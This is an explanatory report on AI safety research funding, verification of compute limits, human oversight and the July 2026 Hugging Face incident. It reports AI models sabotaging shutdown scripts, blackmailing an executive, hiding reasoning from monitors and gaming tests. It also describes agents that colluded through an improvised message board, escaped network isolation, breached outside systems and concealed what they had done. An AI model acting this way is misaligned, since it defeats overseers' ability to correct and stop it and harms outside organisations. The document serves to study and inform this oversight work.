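For the largest developers, funding safety research mostly means deciding which other uses will get less computing power (compute). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The starting case assumes shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, respectively, which are not measurements of any company.

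Safety therefore begins with 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or 9%. There are two simple ways to raise its share to a third. If the extra compute comes from capability research, capability research falls from 50 points to 36.7 and safety rises to 18.3. In Gan's model the pace of research depends on the square root of the compute it receives, so the pace falls to √(36.7/50), or about 86% of what it would have been. If the compute comes from customers instead, capability research keeps its 50 points, safety rises to 25 and customers fall from 45 to 25. Customers lose 44% of their compute, but capabilities advance as quickly as before.

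Whether customers lose less from giving up some compute now or from slower capability research depends on what happens when the period of rapid development ends. If the company can then give customers all its research chips, a delay deprives them of a great deal, so they lose less by giving up some compute now. If chips built for training are poorly suited to serving customers, slower research is the smaller loss. It is also the smaller loss when research takes more than about 64% of compute. According to Gan, at least 73% of the compute spending in one leading developer's 2026 accounts was for purposes other than serving paying customers. This favours taking the compute from capability research, although some of that 73% may be for internal use or for safety itself.

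The model's results also support spending early, because safety knowledge gained at the start reduces every later risk. In a scenario where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, early safety research paid for by customers lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a conditional scenario, not as estimates of real probabilities. They also assume that safety research works.

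### What the research would cover

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio and 87 co-authors, 2025) divides AI safety research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because Casper and Mindermann concluded from the growing number of incidents that preventing harm is not enough.

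One unsolved problem in risk assessment is how to estimate the worst a model might do. The worst behaviour testers find sets only a minimum, since they may have missed something worse. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to reveal that a version of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

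One hard problem in building trustworthy systems is removing dangerous knowledge from a model that anyone can download and retrain. Developers can train a finished model to "unlearn" the knowledge, but Casper and Mindermann report that the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. In one experiment, filtering texts about biological hazards out of the training data made the model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied after training did.

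People who oversee deployed models often rely on reading the reasoning that the models write out. In some experiments where the correct answer to every multiple-choice question was "B", models chose "B" because of that pattern but wrote out a logical argument for it. If developers train a model to keep suspicious reasoning out of what it writes, it may learn to hide that reasoning instead of dropping it. Researchers therefore need ways to ensure that the written reasoning accurately shows how a model reaches its answers.

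A pressing problem for resilience is repairing software quickly enough. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models have increased the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding a weakness doesn't protect a hospital until somebody has written a fix and the hospital has installed it, and an attacker may have found the same weakness.

### What rivals can share

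The Singapore Consensus also identifies research that competitors could work on together, which Casper and Mindermann call "areas of mutual interest". Work qualifies if sharing it gives a rival little competitive advantage and everyone benefits from the result. They compare this cooperation to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information about aviation safety.

A filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data qualifies easily, since no developer wants such material in its model and the filter is easy to copy. Carefully defined risk thresholds may also qualify, and so may ways of managing open-weight models, because those models cross borders. A technique that makes agents far more reliable would often not qualify, because customers pay for reliability.

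The writers drew on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, then revised the text over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The list is therefore a good guide to what people in rival companies will agree to, but weaker evidence of what their employers will share, since the participants spoke only for themselves.

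### How to check a limit on training runs

Tools for verification are among the areas of mutual interest. For example, if a group of countries agreed that nobody could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until inspectors had tested it, they would need tools to check that developers were complying.

Verifiers would first need to know how many chips a violation would take. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days. With 29,000 chips, a developer could finish in 100 days, but with 1,000 it would take almost eight years. Newer chips are faster, but verifiers could still ignore small hidden stocks and concentrate on large ones.

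The next step is to locate the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines an agreement under which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and countries report each chip's location to an international organisation. Chips suitable for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them. If inspectors found thousands of chips in an undeclared warehouse, they could prove a violation without showing what the chips had been used for.

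The register would fail if someone could make chips in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secret chip production as very difficult and rates inspections of chip factories as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would check stocks, install cameras and interview employees. Chips sold before the register existed would be harder to trace.

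The verifiers must then find out what the declared chips were used for. Developers already keep records of their training runs, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists examining such records and visiting data centres among its methods. But a developer could falsify its records or split one large run into several that look unrelated.

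A chip could provide better evidence by producing a signed statement of who ran what on it, where, and how much computation they used. Casper and Mindermann explain that such hardware could prove the facts a verifier needs while keeping the model and data secret. Verifiers would add up the operations to see whether any developer had passed the limit. They would also have to check the hardware for tampering, by examining the chip's design and testing finished chips chosen at random. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that today's chips would probably not withstand tampering by a state.

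Visits to data centres would help inspectors match chips to the register and look for signs of tampering. Arms control inspectors have made similar visits to count the warheads on nuclear missiles. But a training run is harder to verify than a warhead, because an inspector can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

If the run did exceed the limit, the inspectors would need to test the model without being able to steal it. In a double-blind test, the evaluator can't see the model's internal numbers and the developer can't see the questions. Such tests are technically possible, but Casper and Mindermann note that practice lags behind what engineers could build.

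Insiders can expose violations that technical checks miss. An engineer may know about an undeclared data centre or a false set of records, and could report it if the law protected them from dismissal or prosecution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that whistleblowers are likely because states would only sign such an agreement if worry about AI were widespread. This argument is less convincing for a small military team in a country that imprisons people for leaks. The paper also proposes sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips.

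| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' training records | Size of a declared run | Exist, but developers report them themselves |
| Cloud providers' records | Whether customers train or run models | Technically available; not part of any AI treaty |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden chips or false records | Exists in some laws, including California's; proposed internationally |
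| Statements signed by chips | Who ran what, where and how much | Components exist; a system that could resist states does not |
| Double-blind testing | Results of a confidential safety test | Feasible in principle, with little use so far |
| International chip register | Who holds chips, and where | Proposed |
| Inspection of factories and data centres | Hidden production, missing chips, tampering | Established for nuclear weapons; proposed for AI |

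Even a complete system would leave most AI research outside this rule. The research institute Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes on experiments, which could stay below the limit. A government enforcing the one-third target would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which neither chips nor cloud providers can do reliably.

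### The request for tools to set the pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools of this kind. The letter had 1,134 signatories at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

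The letter did not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises its argument that no company or country can slow development alone. According to the letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Without verification, a company that slowed down could not know whether its rivals had kept a promise to do the same.

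The signatories were most concerned about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. A limit on training runs would do little to slow this, because AI agents could run thousands of small experiments. Verifiers would need to examine the companies' internal work and measure how much of the research AI was doing. Casper and Mindermann write that even basic measures, such as how research effort divides between humans and AI, still need development. Fortune describes the letter's wording as slightly vague, perhaps unavoidably, since nobody can yet specify the tools in detail.

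The signatories' support is evidence that people who know the work think the tools are worth building, but not that their employers would accept inspections. The letter was addressed to a government whose representative had rejected global governance of AI five months earlier.

### Whether the research produces results

Some safety research has clearly worked. Besides the success with filtered training data, developers have made their models' safeguards much harder to get round, and leading models now invent facts less often. These improvements make failures rarer but don't rule them out. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. The benefits of trying to understand models by examining their internal workings are less certain, and Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how much practical value this adds over simpler methods.

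AI may be able to do some of this research. Developers already use it to automate parts of safety testing and oversight. If it could also do reliable safety research, a shortage of specialists would matter less, and safety work might keep up with automated capability research.

The difficulty with automated safety research is checking the results. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in the paper on compute, write the simulations and edit the draft, then checked all the output. A person can verify algebra line by line, but an AI system's claim that another AI system is safe is much harder to verify, particularly if both have the same fault. Casper and Mindermann point out that nobody has verified the alignment of AI systems that act as overseers. They also list whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capability research as something that still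 needs measuring.

### Where more money might not help

Safety research can make AI more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop this method, which later helped turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT. Casper and Mindermann warn against "safetywashing", using safety to justify work that brings no net gain in safety. They apply the warning to research on overseeing systems cleverer than people, because better oversight could encourage developers to build systems that nobody can reliably monitor.

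There is good reason to be selective about what counts towards a spending target. If companies define "safety" themselves, the cheapest way to meet a one-third target is to relabel existing projects. Filters for dangerous training data, tests for weapons-related abilities and verification hardware carry less of this risk, because they do little to make a model more useful to customers.

Research that a company funds on its own model has the same weakness as the tests it runs itself, because the company decides what to publish. This matters a great deal when the research finds that the company's newest product is safe, but little when it produces a data filter, which others can test. Outside researchers have limited access to the best models and often lack the compute to study them. The 2023 dialogue statement addressed part of the problem by asking governments to fund universities and non-profit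 groups. Bengio and colleagues also suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes it. A promise to buy tamper-resistant chips, for example, would cost the government nothing if every attempt to make them failed.

The field also probably couldn't spend a third of R&D budgets well. At the cost per person implied by the wiki's estimates, $16.7 billion would employ roughly 45,000 to 61,000 researchers, compared with 2,000 to 3,500 now. Much of the money would therefore have to go on compute, or on training people who would take years to become useful. Governments have particular trouble hiring. EA Crux Project estimates that they have fewer than 20 specialists in safety evaluation and need over 100, while their salary caps are 50–70% below what industry pays. A larger budget could help to close that pay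 gap, though these figures are as rough as the wiki's others.

More research also can't help where developers ignore what researchers already know. Casper and Mindermann write that established methods could probably have prevented some of the recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. In such cases developers lacked a reason to use the safeguards, and a customer, court or regulator might have given them one more cheaply than a laboratory could.

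## Keeping AI systems under human oversight

An AI system may do something nobody foresaw, however well its developers train and test it. Human oversight is people's ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. Few politicians oppose it, and 22 countries declared in September 2026 that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Agreement is easy partly because "human oversight" covers several very different arrangements.

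### Approval, supervision and authority over use

Under the strictest oversight, a person approves each action. The AI travel agent with the 50-euro rule would show its owner every ticket and wait for approval before buying it.

Under supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The owner might see a running list of purchases with a cancel button next to each.

Authority over use is the power to decide whether the system runs and for which tasks. A company's managers, a regulator or a court can have this authority. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission named the three arrangements "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command".

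Requiring a person to approve every action gives the most control in principle, but each approval takes attention, and people soon tire of it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions to supervising the agent, rather than giving up on oversight. They were also watching their own projects, so they had more reason to pay attention than a reviewer hired to watch somebody else's.

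People with authority over an AI system's use don't have to follow its individual actions, but they need to hear about problems from the people who do. Their power shrinks as an organisation comes to depend on the system. A hospital that has let an agent run its appointments for three years, and no longer employs anyone who remembers the old method, can't easily switch the agent off.

If a law requires "human oversight" without saying which arrangement it means, companies can choose the cheapest.

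### What a measurable requirement would contain

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement covering intervention, reversibility and accountability, though all three are measurable in principle.

A tester could measure intervention for the travel agent by planting 100 forbidden purchases among the real ones and recording how many the overseer stops and how quickly. Airports similarly use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. Reversibility would be the share of purchases the owner can cancel and the cost of cancelling them. For accountability, an auditor could pick purchases at random and check whether the records show who could have stopped each one and who must pay for it.

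The Panel also found that adding a human reviewer does not by itself improve outcomes. The best general evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was largest on decisions, such as whether a review is fake. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people then overruled correct answers.

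These experiments mostly concern advice on single decisions, whereas an agent takes a long series of actions. They still show that lawmakers can't assume a reviewer makes a system safer unless someone has measured the effect.

### Four steps, with an illustrative calculation

Oversight can prevent harm only if the harmful act comes to a person's attention. That person must then understand what the agent is doing, correctly judge that it is harmful, and stop it in time.

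The following example illustrates this with invented numbers. A company runs 1,000 agents, which together take 60,000 actions an hour. Its ten reviewers can each check one action a minute, or 600 an hour in total. Suppose 60 of the 60,000 actions are harmful.

If the reviewers check 1% of actions at random, they see about 1% of the harmful acts. Suppose they understand and correctly judge 80% of these, and stop 70% of those in time. They stop 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56% of harmful acts, or about one every three hours. To check every action, the company would need 1,000 reviewers, one for each agent.

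If software filters the actions first and shows reviewers 90% of the harmful ones, the reviewers halt about half of all harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%).

This assumes that the filter raises no more than 600 alerts an hour. Since 54 of those would be real, at most 546 can be false alarms, so the filter can wrongly flag only 0.9% of harmless actions. If it wrongly flags 3%, it raises about 1,850 alerts an hour, and the reviewers can check fewer than a third of them.

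| | Random checks | Filter, up to 600 alerts an hour | Filter, about 1,850 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts that a reviewer sees | 1% | 90% | 29% |
| Understood and judged correctly | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Stopped in time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Harmful acts halted | 0.56% | 50% | 16% |
| Halted out of 60 an hour | 0.3 | 30 | 10 |

Even in the good case, 91% of alerts could be false alarms, which makes it hard to keep judging 80% of harmful acts correctly. Hospitals have the same trouble with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. They were right to override many of them, but a doctor who has dismissed 20 useless warnings will probably read the next one less carefully.

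The company could instead hold every flagged action until a reviewer has decided. Reviewers would then always be able to act in time, and the share halted would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Only 1% of actions would have to wait for approval, while the rest would be supervised. This seems the most promising design for large numbers of agents, although its success depends on the filter.

Some harmful plans take several actions, which gives reviewers more chances to stop them. If a plan needs five actions and reviewers have an independent 50.4% chance of halting each one, they will halt at least one about 97% of the time. But the chances are rarely independent. A filter that misses the first action may miss the other four for the same reason, and an agent that hides one action may also hide the rest.

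### Surfacing and understanding what agents do

A monitor works better if it can read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model watch another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught about 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it could also read the reasoning, compared with about 60% when it saw only the actions.

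The 95% figure applies to a model that wrote openly about cheating. Other models often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

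Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages are out of date. The experiments still show that a monitor's success at detecting one kind of misbehaviour is a poor guide to how well it will detect another.

Monitoring can also detect an act before it does any harm. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the agent wrote them as a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent reads.

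### Judging correctly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when there is good reason to doubt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or education did. So a company that wants good reviewers should perhaps look for sceptics, and should make rejecting an action as easy as approving it.

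Professional training helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists had the scan in front of them and knew how to read it, which put them in a far better position than a reviewer who has one minute to assess each of an AI agent's many actions.

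Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, a reviewer who relies on AI for years may become less able to notice when it is wrong.

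### Stopping in time, and the shutdown experiments

The final step assumes that the system stops when someone tells it to. The UN Panel reported in July that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Palisade Research, a non-profit group in California, ran the best-known experiments.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments in which models solved a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish, and it could edit the file that controlled the shutdown. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven. They later tested more models and different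 wordings, and some models interfered in up to 97% of runs.

Researchers dispute why the models interfered with the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and put the problems first. When they told o3 and one of Google's models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade replied that some models it tested still interfered despite clear instructions.

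Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation fits the results better than a wish to survive does, because changing a few words made such a large difference. Their explanation is only partly reassuring, since real instructions are often ambiguous and a manager who wants to stop an agent in an emergency should not have to find the right phrase. Whichever explanation is right, the off switch must be somewhere the agent cannot edit, so that it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

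Another widely quoted experiment is also hard to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at an invented company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement, so the figure does not measure how often this would happen in an ordinary office. Models can also recognise tests. In one version, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it wrote that it was a test.

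Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers who badly wanted a result read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want". The shutdown experiments now have fairly good controls, because the dispute over wording led both sides to run controlled comparisons.

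### What oversight missed in the Hugging Face incident

The question became a practical one in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI has since published a technical report on what happened, with an unusually frank account of the warnings its staff received.

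The first signs came in May, during training. OpenAI had accidentally given an agent a task that was impossible without internet access, and the agent tried to bypass the internet block. Other agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a kind of message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents were using the board and that there had been some forbidden internet access.

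On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff correctly traced the activity to the test and the improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the known weaknesses, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

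On 8 July agents built another message board and reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, using login details they had found online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without yet knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day, and began containing the agents.

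| Date in 2026 | What surfaced | Where oversight failed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message board and forbidden internet access | Staff did not turn the observation into a company-wide response |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, traced to the test | Responders judged that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Administrator-level control of the internal service | Leaders did not understand how the agents were communicating |
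| 8–18 July | Nothing that led OpenAI to act | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Suspicious internal activity | Containment began after the break-in was over |

The surfacing step failed only in the last stage. On three earlier occasions, people saw at least part of what was happening but misunderstood it, misjudged it or fixed only the immediate weakness. If the responders had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have ended two weeks before the break-in. A better filter would not have helped that day, because the alert had already reached someone who could have acted on it.

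OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have identified the activity as unsafe. That may well be true, but the company wasn't using them on its most capable models during a test of dangerous abilities. Its plan now includes monitoring agents' reasoning, stronger isolation and a central team for responding to incidents.

METR also investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR's summary, reproduced in Pacifici (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. Except where METR noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the team could have read only a small part closely. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about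 humans losing control* reports that the investigators found agents dividing up the work and sharing discoveries. Some also tried to interfere with their own scores or to conceal what they had done.

### The UN Panel's brief of September 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous system, limit what it does or stop it. The definition does not require the system to be conscious or the loss to be permanent.

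According to the brief, people may lose control of a system when three things coincide. The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend, it is skilled enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings give it the chance. All three were present in July. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which nobody had asked them to do. They were skilled enough to find weaknesses in the software that its makers didn't know about. Their environment included impossible tasks, shared credentials and an alert that staff did not act on.

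Developers could in theory break the chain at any of these points, but they are competing to raise capability and are unlikely to stop. In practice, they can therefore intervene only in the goals that training produces and the environment in which agents run.

Making an AI system more capable does not correct a misaligned goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's explanation that an ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, and that a better system will make fewer such errors. But if a system has the wrong goal, better planning makes it pursue that goal more effectively.

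For this reason the Panel's members call for system-level assurance, meaning evidence that covers both the AI and everything around it, and that still holds as agents become more capable. The travel agent's company would have to show that the model usually follows the 50-euro rule, and also that the payment card declines larger sums, that an alert reaches somebody at three in the morning, and that this person is allowed to cancel the purchase. What happened in July supports this approach, because the Panel found that network isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and response had all failed at once.

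In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control, but doesn't treat this as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. It presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, not recommendations. The press release is more dramatic, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

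News reports went further than the Panel, which had suggested only that AI safety "may be becoming" an issue for countries' shared security as well as one for companies to manage. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported this as a statement that safety "must no longer" be treated as merely a corporate matter.

The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, so it interprets the known facts but adds little new evidence about what happened.

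### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, mark exams or help run critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products. The duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. The people in charge must be able to:

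- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

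This list is sensible and covers all four steps, but it contains no numbers. A recruitment firm can train staff about automation bias and install a stop button without finding out how many bad decisions the staff catch. Staff who are aware of the bias may also fail to resist it. Technical standards could eventually supply the measurements.

Article 14 fits AI agents poorly, mainly because it is designed for systems whose output a person considers before anything happens, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. An agent may have written to the applicants, rejected half of them and booked the interviews before anyone looks. The power to reverse an output is of little use when 300 people have already read the email.

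Stopping an agent in a safe state is also harder than it sounds. If somebody stops an AI travel agent after it has cancelled a family's old hotel but before it has booked the new one, the family has no room. If a thousand agents share information and somebody stops one, the others may carry on its work.

The law also classifies systems as high-risk mostly by intended use, and a general-purpose agent may have hundreds of uses. An AI agent that books travel is not high-risk, but if its user asks it to shortlist nannies, it may have moved into a high-risk category that its developer never planned for. The developer and the user could then disagree about who should have arranged human oversight.

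Article 14 would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident. Testing a model's hacking ability is not among the high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. This exemption made sense when an unreleased model could do little damage outside the laboratory.

### Near risk, remote risk or bad engineering

Experts disagree about what the same events mean. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that loss of control is already happening. According to Hindustan Times, he told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps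 hundreds of billions of dollars.

The UN Panel's brief acknowledges that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others consider both highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Somebody can accept everything in OpenAI's report and still consider these outcomes highly unlikely, because the agents were trying to get a better test result and people stopped them. For a permanent loss of control, agents would have to keep resources that people were actively trying to take back, which is much harder than going unnoticed for 11 days.

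*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the whole discussion concerns the wrong subject. In their view, OpenAI's system did not fail. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The Panel explains that words like "cheat" are shorthand, yet later describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group. Tucker and colleagues think it is a mistake to read intentions into the agents' messages, which they regard as plausible text that the models produced from their training and context.

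A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the Hugging Face incident. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that these investigators may end up preparing OpenAI's legal defence if they study the model's behaviour instead of the managers' decisions. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as the result of misaligned strategies.

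The record supports these critics on several points. People set the impossible task, shared the credentials and let the test continue on 27 June. The UN Panel itself says the immediate lesson is that cybersecurity basics were overlooked. And Hugging Face needs to know who will pay, whatever the agents "really" intended.

The argument is weaker as a reason to stop worrying about the models. A system that takes harmful shortcuts whenever it has a fixed goal and weak limits will do so again in the next badly designed environment, and companies regularly build such environments. Whether we call this misalignment or bad engineering, someone has to change both the system's behavior and its environment.

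After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had reached real organisations, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*. Anthropic blamed its infrastructure and not the models' alignment. That explanation is more convincing than it would be for OpenAI, whose agents repeatedly got past a barrier. In Anthropic's case, a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models had been told that everything was simulated. One model stopped when it determined that it had reached a real company's systems. Two others did not stop, and one of them uploaded a malicious software package to a public site.

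The disagreement also affects the choice of remedy. Tucker and colleagues think the need to hold companies liable for the damage justifies action, without relying on a disputed catastrophe. The brief they criticise had already warned that liability is hard to apply to advanced AI, because courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and some losses could be too large for one company to cover. Liability looks well suited to an incident like July's, where the victim and the responsible company are both known. It would be much less useful for the event Amodei fears, because no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

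A developer could narrow the dispute by running the same agents in a securely isolated environment, once with solvable tasks and once with impossible ones, and letting outsiders count the escape attempts. If the attempts nearly disappeared when the tasks were solvable, the case that bad engineering is to blame would be much stronger. If agents kept trying to escape even when they could solve the task honestly, better isolation would only hide the problem, and it would have to keep working as the agents improved.

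## Common standards and coordination between governments

Testers in London and Tokyo might each give the AI travel agent 100 bookings and count how often it breaks the 50-euro rule. If the London team reports two violations and the Tokyo team nine, the agent may behave worse in Japanese, or the Tokyo team may have counted purchases that the owner approved afterwards. Until the teams agree on what counts as a violation, neither government can rely on the other's result, and each has to pay for its own full test.

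A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test, manage or report something. Politicians who call for common AI standards rarely say which of these they mean, and countries that agree on one may still differ widely on the others.

### What countries can share

Vocabulary is the easiest thing for governments to share. An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly but never ran them. Without shared terms, one regulator might have recorded this as an incident, another as a near miss and a third not at all, so comparing their totals would be pointless. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard from 2022, defines the basic terms of AI, and the EU based its legal definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's, though these definitions do not make any system safer.

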